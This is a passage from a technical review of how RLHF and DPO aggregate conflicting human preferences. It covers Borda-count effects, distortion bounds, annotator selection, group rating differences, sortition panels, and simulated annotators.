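| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (50%) | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B | 40% | (50%) | 100% | 0.63 |
| C | 40% | 0% | (50%) | 0.30 |

If annotators compare only A and B, the reward model scores A higher. If the same annotators, with the same preferences, compare all three responses equally often, it scores B highest, because everyone prefers B to C. The fitted scores are then about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so the reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although A beats B 60% of the time in the data. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to produce each response and the drift penalty is 0.1. After training,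 it produces A about 98% of the time if annotators saw only A and B. If they also saw C, it produces B about 95% of the time and almost never produces C.

In this population, B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled outputs. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, which can change that share. Adding three rewordings of A to the pool cuts C's share from a third to a sixth and puts A first. Adding three rewordings of B instead also cuts C's share to a sixth, so B loses its lead to A.

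Halpern and colleagues describe a correction for near-duplicates that gives an output less weight when many others are similar to it. The correction depends on a measure of similarity, so the developer still has to decide when two answers count as the same. Choosing which candidate responses to sample is therefore part of choosing how to combine people's views.

It is debatable whether B is the wrong winner. Forty percent of people rank A last, while nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower group. Critics object that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

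### What comparisons can and cannot reveal

*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that training does rank outputs by average utility if hidden context adds a random amount to each output's value, drawn independently for each output from the same distribution. The differences between these amounts must also be centred on zero, with some chance of being small. Ordinary lapses in judgement may roughly meet these conditions, but differences in values usually do not, because a person's values affect many outputs at once and matter much more for some outputs than for others. In the grant example, G's value ranges from 0 to 10, while M's ranges from 0 to 1.

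A single reward model can misrank outputs even when majorities don't outvote people with more at stake. Suppose 60% of people value one output at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value a second at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values a third at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair a majority prefers the output with the higher average. Training still ranks the second output first, with a Borda count of 0.60 against 0.57 for the first, because 90% of people prefer the second to the third, while only 60% prefer the first to the third.

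A better algorithm would not solve this in general, because populations with different average utilities can produce identical comparisons. Suppose everyone values output a at 0. In one population, half the people value output b at 3 and half at −1, so its average utility is 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, so its average utility is −1. Output b wins exactly half its comparisons with a in both populations, so a developer could not tell the two populations apart even with unlimited comparisons.

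A developer cannot tell from win rates whether dissenting labels are errors, because M would also win 80% of its comparisons with G if everyone preferred M but 40% of the answers were random clicks.

These examples assume that people always pick the output they value more. If they sometimes pick the other one, and do so more often when the difference in value is small, their inconsistency gives information about how much they care. Suppose each user in the grant example follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own values as scores. Users who value M at 1 and G at 0 then pick M 73% of the time, while those who value G at 10 almost always pick G. M's share of wins falls from 80% to 58%. If all the values were a tenth as large, G would win 53% of comparisons, and training would rank G above M, as average utility does.

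The difference comes from the shape of σ, which is nearly straight for small gaps in value and flattens for large ones. Doubling a small gap moves the win rate about twice as far from 50%, but widening a large gap barely changes the win rate, because a person can't choose G more than 100% of the time.

### DPO with several types of user

DPO combines preferences in the same way, although it trains no separate reward model. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) modelled a population made up of different types of user, each with its own reward function and each choosing according to the Bradley–Terry model. They proved that, with unlimited data, DPO increases an output's probability relative to the starting policy more when the output has a higher Borda count.

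In one example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly favour long summaries (worth 4 to them, against 1 for medium and 0 for short). Another third favour short ones just as strongly, and the last third slightly prefer medium ones (worth 1, against 0 for the others). Medium summaries have the highest Borda count even though their average reward is lower (1, against 1.33 for both long and short), a result they call the promotion of mediocrity.

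But the effect is tiny with these numbers. Medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative. With an even starting policy and a drift penalty of 0.1, DPO would produce medium summaries about 36% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Users would get an average reward of about 1.21, compared with about 1.33 from the best policy under the same penalty. If people always chose the summary they valued more, medium summaries would win two-thirds of the time and the distortion would be much larger.

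Shirali and colleagues also looked for reversals in real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how strongly different groups favoured each answer option, then calculated how the Borda ranking would change if annotators saw some options more often than others. The ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option could change for 136 of those. For half of the 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

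One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With even sampling, the Borda count put the third of four options first, although each political group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The calculations suggest that reversals can occur outside invented examples, but that most rankings would stay the same under any choice of sampling. The evidence about RLHF is indirect because the options were people's reports about themselves and the researchers inferred the strength of preference from a statistical model.

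### What a developer gains by knowing who answered

Shirali and colleagues proved that nobody can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even when people choose by the Bradley–Terry model. One of their proofs adds more and more indifferent people to the population and scales up everyone else's rewards to keep the averages the same. As it does so, the comparisons get closer to an even split.

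A small amount of information about annotators allows a partial correction. DPO in effect treats the average of σ(gap) across people as if it were σ(average gap). The two differ because σ is curved, and the error grows as people's gaps vary more. The researchers' corrected version predicts the chance that an output wins as

σ(average gap) + (α/2) × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap across people,

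where σ″ measures the curvature of σ and α sets the strength of the correction. Theory suggests an α of 1, and ordinary DPO corresponds to 0. To estimate the variance, the developer needs pairs of comparisons by the same person, though not the person's name or background. A second model learns how often one person's two choices go together. In a small simulation with three types of user, an α of 1 moved the policy towards the outputs with the highest average reward, and larger values moved it further.

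If every type of user labels every pair, the developer can learn the best policy exactly, given enough data, by keeping only the pairs on which all types agree. With n equally common types, the chance that a unanimous group chose the second output is σ(n × average gap), so the developer can infer the average reward from unanimous verdicts. But this discards a lot of data. In the summary example, all three types would agree less than 2% of the time when comparing a short summary with a long one. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, no loss function of this direct kind can also learn from the disagreements and still guarantee the best policy.

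They tested the unanimity method by training Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on comparisons labelled by three types of simulated user who preferred different response lengths. The method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average reward to 93.9%, from 89.6% when training on one random user's label per pair. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

The comparison favours the unanimity method because the researchers polled the simulated users repeatedly on each pair until all three agreed. Each unanimous label therefore used at least three answers, and often many more, while each ordinary label used one. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain would remain if both methods used the same number of answers. The choice between DPO and a reward model made a much larger difference, about 22 points, than the handling of disagreement.

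The researchers suggest a more practical method for developers who know each annotator's type. They can train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and use the result to relabel the data before running DPO. This uses every comparison, but it requires training and storing several reward models.

### How much average utility can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a wrong ranking can lose, which the Borda theorem does not cover. Its measure, called distortion, is the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that training could lose at most half of the achievable average utility.

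They put every person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a person prefers x to y with probability σ(k × [u(x) − u(y)]). The larger k is, the more reliably people choose the output they value more. With k = 4.6, someone who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the wrong one 1% of the time. For large k, the bounds are roughly as follows.

| | No limit on drift | Limited drift from the starting policy |
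|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between k and k²/4 | Can grow exponentially with k |
| Nash learning | k/2 | k/2 |
| Lowest guarantee possible with one comparison per person | k/2 | k/2 |

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose outputs win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy within the same drift limit. It does this without scores. When k is 4.6, the exact formula gives Nash learning a distortion of 2.34, which guarantees at least 43% of the best average utility. For RLHF without a drift limit, the guarantee is a distortion of at most about 5.5, or at least about 18% of the best average utility.

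Every method loses some average utility because σ flattens for strong preferences. Suppose 19% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 81% value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With k at 4.6, every answer wins about half of its comparisons. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.19, against 0.08 for the others, but it can't be identified from the win rates, and guessing rarely finds it when there are many answers.

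RLHF's exponential loss requires a mismatch between the outputs that people compare and the outputs that the policy can produce. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, most people value output c at 1, output a slightly and output b not at all, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all the comparisons are between c and either a or b. Both a and b usually lose, but the minority's firm support means b loses slightly less often, so it gets a higher score than a. The starting policy almost never produces c, and the drift limit prevents training from making c much more likely. Training therefore mainly shifts the policy from a to b, which only the tiny minority values.

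This construction reduces average utility by a factor of about 6 when k is 4.6 and more than 600 when k is 10. The researchers left open how bad RLHF can be when the compared outputs come from the starting policy itself, as most of them did for InstructGPT. Developers who train on comparisons of another model's outputs are closer to the bad case. Gölz and colleagues showed that RLHF's loss has no upper limit if the sampling also favours particular pairings.

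These bounds are for the worst possible population, and typical losses could be far smaller. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, whose title is more favourable to RLHF. It is by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao, and Haghtalab also worked on the original paper.

Nash learning has a better guarantee, but it doesn't always protect strong minorities either. In the grant example, it would still choose M, because M wins most comparisons. In the three-answer example, it would choose A because A beats each of the others in a majority vote, even though A is the last choice of 40% of people.

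### From the theorem to a trained network

In theory, finite data alone are a manageable problem. Gölz and colleagues showed that for a single prompt with a fixed list of outputs, the extra error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, and more slowly if some outputs rarely appear. Real datasets, however, have thousands of prompts and only a handful of outputs for each. In InstructGPT's data, most comparisons had a single label. Developers therefore don't observe the Borda count for any single prompt, and the reward model has to infer how people would judge an output from comparisons on other prompts.

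*Distributional Preference Learning* ran a simulation that closely matched the theorem's assumptions and found that the learned scores closely followed the Borda count, as predicted. The outputs were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an output's utility equalled the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, its utility was either twice the number or zero, depending on hidden context, and the two were equally likely. Average utility therefore rose steadily, but the Borda count dropped from about 0.9 just below 0.8 to about 0.45 just above it.

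Larger networks can sometimes infer the hidden context from the prompt. The same researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's data, in which annotators judged some replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With the original labels, a model could infer which standard applied, because the harmlessness comparisons mostly came from prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. Disagreement is therefore less harmful when the prompt shows which view is relevant.

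The researchers then gave 187 pairs of replies to reward models based on Llama-2-7B. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful reply to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Labels used for training | Scored the harmful reply higher | Matched human choices about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
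| Both, without saying which | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Training on the mixture produced a compromise that still favoured a harmful reply in a quarter of the pairs. Reward models that predict a spread of scores instead of a single number can flag such conflicts. The experiment shows that hidden context affects a real network, but it didn't measure whether the network ranks replies by Borda count. It also tested only the reward models, so the figures don't show how often a chatbot trained with them would give a harmful answer.

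Networks can also reverse a preference that every annotator shares, which the Borda count never does. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that this can happen when the reward model computes its scores as a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so if other comparisons push the weights strongly in one direction, the best overall fit can reverse the unanimous preference. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. The proofs don't establish how often such reversals happen in practice.

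The theorem is therefore more useful for showing which way training pushes the reward model than for predicting any particular score. More data of the same kind will not make the reward model converge to average utility, but better information about the prompt or the annotator might.

### Is average utility the right standard?

Shirali and colleagues defend averaging people's rewards because comparisons reveal only the gaps between a person's rewards, not the baseline. A rule for combining rewards should therefore give the same ranking whatever the baselines are, and under mild conditions only weighted sums do. This excludes rules that maximise the reward of the worst-off type or the product of everyone's rewards. Among weighted sums, equal weights are the natural choice unless there is a reason to count some people more than others.

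The argument depends on one person's points being worth the same as another's. In the grant example, the values of 1 and 10 were given, but in a Bradley–Terry model of real choices, the scale comes from how consistently each person chooses. A more consistent annotator therefore appears to have stronger preferences and gets more weight in the average, even if both annotators care equally.

Giving more weight to strong preferences also has risks. *Distributional Preference Learning* acknowledges that serving the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". The Borda count limits their influence because each person contributes only a ranking. Anyone who thinks people should count equally, however strongly they feel, may see this limit as a merit. However, the Borda count still gives annotators an incentive to misreport their rankings.

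Gölz and colleagues call high average utility necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population. An average does not show how benefits are distributed. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities favours the first response. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

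A developer who wants a more egalitarian rule needs richer data than one comparison per person, which can't distinguish a population where everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, if those preferences follow a fairly simple structure. That assumption supplies information that Shirali treats as missing, and lets the developer optimise for rules other than the average.

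## Does it matter who gives the feedback?

The choice of annotators matters most where opinion is closely divided. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to follow instructions, so a model can learn this about as well from one group's feedback as from another's. On contested matters, such as what counts as toxic, models trained on different groups' judgements differ measurably, but the differences are small, and the main studies used another language model to measure them.

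### OpenAI's test with new annotators

To choose InstructGPT's annotators, Ouyang and colleagues had candidates flag sensitive text and rank outputs, then measured how often the candidates agreed with the researchers' own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Because the researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, they also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. They looked for about 75% agreement and a grade of 6, without applying either cutoff strictly.

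The screening therefore favoured people who judged as the researchers did. Among the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian and three-quarters were under 35. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

The researchers tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of people it had not learned from. They split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of those left out. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing when predicting new people. This is a good result, since two annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

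This is still weak evidence about the public. All five groups had passed the same screening, followed the same instructions and could ask questions of the same researchers. The unscreened annotators who later approved of InstructGPT still came from the same suppliers. They were also comparing InstructGPT with a much weaker model. The original annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and GPT-3 more often failed to attempt the task at all. Even people with opposite politics can agree that an answer ignores the question. A harder test would compare two models that both follow instructions but differ in tone or values.

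Average accuracy can also hide a reward model's failure for a small group. A model that predicts the preferences of 95% of people with 71% accuracy, and does no better than guessing for the other 5%, would still score about 70% overall. For this reason, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends leaving whole groups, questions or combinations of personal attributes out of training and then testing on them. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned a model to one specific group of people for one application.

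### Why a change of annotators can flip some answers and leave others alone

Suppose 55% of one pool of annotators prefers answer A to answer B, but only 45% of another pool does. If the policy starts out equally likely to produce either answer and the drift penalty is 0.1, training on the first pool's comparisons gives a policy that produces A 88% of the time, compared with 12% for the second pool's. If the shares are 90% and 80% instead, the same ten-point difference hardly matters, because both policies produce A more than 99.99% of the time.

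This assumes that the reward model fits each split exactly, which a real one would not. But it suggests that if a developer replaces its annotators, most behaviour will stay the same and some contested answers will reverse. A test that averages over ordinary prompts could easily miss the reversals.

### How groups rated the same responses

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from different groups and compared the models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses.

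All the prompts concerned gender. The researchers picked them by keyword from existing tests of harmful and biased behaviour, and one was the question of why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. A small model without safety filters wrote the responses. For some responses, the researchers told it to answer as a believer in patriarchy, a Republican voter or an empathetic person.

The paper reports that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women did. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82 and is easy to misread as an 18% lower score. If half the women agree that a response is toxic, the ratio implies that about 45% of otherwise similar men do. The table converts each significant difference the same way.

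| Comparison | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if half the second group agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men and women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives and liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black and White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black and White participants | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
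| People aged 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Members of the same group disagreed a great deal with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, and ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the political and ethnic groups. A person's group is therefore a poor guide to how they will rate a response, even where the group averages differ.

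### Models trained on each group's ratings

The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each side of three comparisons. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and marked emotional awareness as yes or no.

Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants' ratings. Each difference means that GPT-4o-mini judged about five more responses in every hundred to be emotionally aware. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

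Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised that score by only 0.083, so the political and ethnic gaps were more than half as large as the gain. The choice of annotators may therefore matter more for emotional awareness than for toxicity. But the models trained on a single group's ratings had much less data. For example, only 138 participants were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

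Ali and colleagues found no significant spillover of group differences from one measure to the other. For example, the women's and men's models did not differ detectably in emotional awareness, and the political and ethnic pairs did not differ detectably in toxicity. Training on one quality did affect the other, however, since models trained on toxicity ratings alone gained 0.068 in emotional awareness, nearly as much as models trained on ratings of emotional awareness.

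Black and conservative participants rated responses higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One reason is that DPO learns from which responses people rate above others, so rating all responses higher does not by itself affect training. The other is that GPT-4o-mini judged every model by the same definition of emotional awareness. A lower score could mean that the models learned less from a group's ratings, or that they learned an idea of emotional awareness that this definition did not capture. To find out which, researchers would have to ask Black and conservative participants to judge the trained models.

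Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time. Random errors in the other 15% would mostly cancel out over many responses, but a consistent bias towards one group's style would not. A sample of 50 responses is too small to detect a bias of a few points.

The similar results across seven models suggest that the gap does not depend on the choice of model. But all seven learned from the same participants, so the published p-values do not show whether another sample of liberals and conservatives would produce the same gap. Two training runs can probably also differ by a few points for reasons unrelated to values. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, one model gained 4.5 points after training on White participants' ratings of emotional awareness and 1.9 after training on Black participants' ratings, though those ratings have nothing to do with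 general knowledge.

The choice of prompts and models also limits the findings. Men and women are especially likely to disagree about toxicity when the questions are provocative ones about gender, and the models were all "uncensored" versions, so there was a lot of toxicity for training to remove. A commercial chatbot answering questions about cooking or code would probably show smaller differences.

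### Keeping, averaging or discarding the disagreement

The same study compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. The middle column shows an estimate of how many labels each one kept, based on the study's finding that people gave different ratings to about 85% of the responses.

| Ratings used for training | Labels kept | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | 0.242 |
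| Average for each response, rounded | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Most common rating for each response | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | About 260 | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues concluded that preserving disagreement works 53% better than majority voting, but the conditions had very different amounts of data. The full-consensus condition had about a twentieth as many labels as the one that kept every rating, which could explain much of why it did poorly.

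The three versions with one label per response make a fairer comparison. Averaging did 45% better than majority voting and, with a third as many labels, came close to the version that used every rating. Averaging keeps some information about how strongly people felt, though it doesn't preserve disagreement, since a response rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as one rated 3 and 3. Majority voting loses the information about strength, and with about three raters and five possible ratings it often ends in a tie, which the researchers broke at random. That probably explains why it did little better than using one person's rating.

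A bigger fall in toxicity means that training pushed the models further in one direction, but they do not necessarily represent the participants more faithfully.

The scale results need a similar correction. Training on the five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, against 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a binary one. But participants used only the five-point scale, and the researchers made the other versions by merging ratings. Leaving out neutral ratings, the only difference between the three-point and binary versions, accounts for 0.027 of the 0.044 gap between five points and two. The experiment measures the effect of discarding information after collecting it. People who face a yes-or-no question from the start might answer differently.

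The training algorithm made a larger difference than the choice of annotator group. On a mixture of toxicity and emotional awareness ratings, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation, which favours outputs that score above the average of several attempts at the same prompt, lowered it by 0.020. That gap is about four times the one between models trained on women's and men's feedback.

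### Training on one group and testing on another

Other researchers have tested whether a model that learns one group's choices can predict another's, which avoids relying on a single judge. *WorldPM* (2025) trained separate preference models on data from StackExchange, Reddit, Quora and the HelpSteer2 dataset, then tested each on the others. The StackExchange model transferred best and did nearly as well as some published preference models on general tests, although those tests covered very different material from StackExchange. The paper concluded that general human preferences carry over between domains. The sources differ in their subjects as well as their people, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it fits the idea that most communities reward some of the same qualities in an answer.

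Results for demographic groups are less clear. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) trained classifiers on judgements about fairness from one group at a time and tested them on others. Accuracy varied noticeably with both the training group and the test group, but training on a particular group had no clear directional effect. The judgements of women, White people, people over 38 and political independents were easier to predict, perhaps regardless of the training data. A model's low accuracy on a group therefore doesn't prove that the group was missing from the training data, because the group's judgements may be harder to predict even for a model trained on them.

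*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) found a clearer failure to transfer. Its method turns a set of preferences into a short list of written principles, which a language model then follows when judging new pairs. The researchers drew principles from two groups in the PRISM dataset, one that liked the model Mistral-7B unusually well and another, born in a different region, that disliked Llama-2-7B. The principles reconstructed each group's own choices better than a standard judge did, but did not transfer well to the other group. The researchers had selected pairs (30 for one group and 80 for the other) in which group members made their group's distinctive choice, so the result shows that transfer can fail between groups known to differ, but not how often groups differ that much.

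Studies are starting to compare countries. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) further trains a general reward model on the PRISM preferences of one country at a time, for seven countries including Chile, Israel and South Africa. It warns that very high accuracy on a country's own preferences may be a sign of a biased model. Some tests of "new users" involve no people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses eight published reward models as raters, leaving each out in turn to serve as the new user. That can test a training procedure, but people may be less consistent than reward models.

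### A representative panel against the whole pool

If a developer wants a model to reflect a particular public, a small sample that resembles that public might be better than a large one that doesn't. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested this with the PRISM data. They drew a panel by sortition, the random selection within quotas that organisers use to fill citizens' assemblies. The panel matched American adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. They then used DPO to train Llama models on four versions of the data.

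| Training data | People | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The panel | 145 | 5,737 |
| PRISM's own representative American sample | 230 | 9,541 |
| Everyone, weighted by their chance of joining a panel | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |

The evaluation measured the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The resulting ranking matched the order in the table. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the panel's version beat the unweighted version 61.8% of the time.

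Better representation of Americans probably does not explain this. Only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States, yet the panel's model beat the model trained on the American sample 57.6% of the time when judged by a standard that Americans had written. The weighted version's training objective equals the panel objective averaged over all the panels that the lottery might have drawn, but it beat the unweighted version only 52.0% of the time. The benefit of matching American demographics may therefore be closer to two percentage points than to twelve.

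The ranking also follows dataset size, from smallest to largest. Every model received the same number of training updates, so the panel's model was trained on each comparison about 20 times on average, and the model that used everyone's feedback was trained on each one twice. Sana and colleagues then shortened training on the two small datasets so that those models changed by about as much as the others. The ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, so heavier training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Chance in who was selected for the panel could also have contributed, and panels of 145 people drawn without quotas would be a useful comparison.

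Small panels also give less precise estimates. On a question that divides the public evenly, a random sample of 145 people typically misses the true split by about four percentage points, compared with just over one point for 1,394 people. As a rough guide, the small panel is more accurate only if the larger pool's answers are skewed by more than about four points.

### Experts and crowd workers

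There is little direct evidence on whether experts' feedback trains better models than crowd workers' feedback. The MultiPref dataset would allow a comparison, because each pair has two expert and two crowd-worker labels. But *ResponseRank*, which trained reward models on this dataset, picked one of the four labels at random for each pair and then tested against the majority of all four. On that test, a model trained only on the experts' labels could score worse where experts and crowd workers disagreed, even if the experts were right.

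In theory, whether several crowd workers can replace an expert depends on whether the question has a correct answer that the workers can find. If each worker is right 70% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%, so five workers beat one expert who is right 80% of the time. On a specialist question where each worker is right 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding workers makes it worse. Adding workers also doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, such as trusting a fluent answer. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's annotators to skip items that required expertise they lacked, which limits such errors but leaves those subjects with less feedback.

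Expertise doesn't make an annotator a better judge of matters of taste. A doctor can judge better than most people whether a dose is safe, but not whether a chatbot should be talkative.

### When does a broader pool make the model better?

Whether a broader pool of annotators improves a model depends on the standard used to judge it, which in turn depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision counts because they represent the people affected, even if the designers disagree.

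If annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgement on their behalf, a broader pool has no value in itself. InstructGPT mostly used annotators this way, since its researchers selected people who agreed with them. Hiring people with different views would have made the labels a less accurate record of the researchers' judgement.

A broader pool of annotators can improve feedback when annotators supply evidence. Coyne separates diversity, which means including many kinds of people, from representativeness, which means including them in the same proportions as the population. Diversity helps find harms that outsiders would overlook. For example, a few people who recognise a slur can reveal a problem even if their group makes up 1% of the population. Representativeness matters for estimating what a community thinks, because a pool with too many members of a small group would make the estimate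 wrong.

When annotators are treated as an authority, changing the pool changes whose decision the model follows, and no test of accuracy can show that the change is an improvement. The argument for it has to be about fairness or legitimacy. The panel experiment involves both accuracy and authority. If its American principles are the target, a model can get measurably closer to them, but replacing them with principles that Bangladeshis have voted on might change the ranking without any model becoming better or worse in general.

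The difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings in Ali's study has two possible interpretations. If toxicity is a fact about how much harm a response does, and women notice harm that men miss, then women's ratings are better evidence of toxicity. If toxicity depends on each person's threshold for calling a response toxic, then training on women's ratings only changes the threshold the model learns. GPT-4o-mini's scores don't show which interpretation is right, because they only measure how far each model moved on GPT-4o-mini's own scale.

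Recruiting more kinds of people also achieves little if later steps remove their influence. Coyne calls it self-defeating to recruit people for their different experiences of harm and then average their answers, or to ask about community standards and then drop annotators who disagree with the designers. The responses that annotators compare may also be too similar to reflect their different preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that people in five countries varied more in their preferences than 21 language models did in their responses. Some reward models also handle a more varied pool of annotators poorly. In simulated control tasks, *PrefMoE* (2026) found that several performed worse when the same number of comparisons came from more annotators.

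Coyne recommends dividing the work among several groups instead of looking for one ideal pool of annotators. A developer could ask specialists whether a medical answer is correct, people from many backgrounds whether it could hurt someone, and a representative panel how to weigh helpfulness against harm. Each group would need its own instructions and checks. Low agreement would be a warning sign among the specialists, but on the panel it might simply reflect a divided public. The developer would also have to accept panel decisions it dislikes. Coyne argues that a developer that advertises the panel but keeps overruling it appears to hand over responsibility that it has in fact kept.

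## How do agents in simulated environments cope with conflicting feedback?

When researchers change a language model's annotators, people can disagree about whether the new model is better, because they disagree about what a good answer is. Simulated control tasks are easier to judge because they have a true reward, such as the score in a video game or points for how fast a simulated robot walks. Researchers hide this reward during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, and then use it to score the trained policy, so any damage from conflicting labels appears as a lower score.

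A known reward also lets researchers simulate annotators with a program. They can then change one thing at a time, such as the share of wrong labels, the number of annotators or the mix of goals. The drawback is that any feedback that departs from the true reward counts as an error. If the benchmark rewards speed, an annotator who prefers a slower, steadier gait looks the same as one who makes mistakes.

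### Simulated annotators and paid ones

The simplest simulated annotator always picks the clip with the higher true reward, which no person does. B-Pref, a benchmark that Lee, Smith and colleagues published in 2021, added human-like faults, and later studies reuse its formula. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, for example, simulated people who choose between clips of H steps with probability

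P(A preferred to B) = σ(β[R(A) − R(B)]), where R = γ^(H−1) r₁ + γ^(H−2) r₂ + … + r_H.

The true rewards at each step are r₁ to r_H. β sets how consistent the annotator is. At 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the annotator always picks the clip with the higher R. A γ below 1 models forgetting by giving earlier steps less weight. With 50 steps and a γ of 0.98, the first step counts about 37% as much as the last. A third number sets the chance of a slip, such as pressing the wrong key. Chhan and colleagues drew these numbers at random to create simulated people, most of whom were wrong between 15% and 40% of the time. An earlier study had measured error rates of 12% to 37% in real people.

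These faults all concern how well people judge. Every annotator built this way has the same goal.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) had about 100 paid workers, instead of a program, compare clips from walking robots, mazes, Atari games and a driving simulator. None of the workers had experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. The researchers then trained agents on the workers' labels, on a program's labels and on the true reward. The table shows some of the results, with robots scored from 0 (a random agent) to 100 (an expert).

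| Task | True reward | Program's labels | Workers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, average of nine datasets | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Driving, share of journeys completed | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| Breakout, game score | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Q*bert, game score | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

People beat a program that knows the true reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because the program only adds up the points within a clip. In Breakout, for instance, a person can probably see that the paddle is about to miss the ball before the score shows it.

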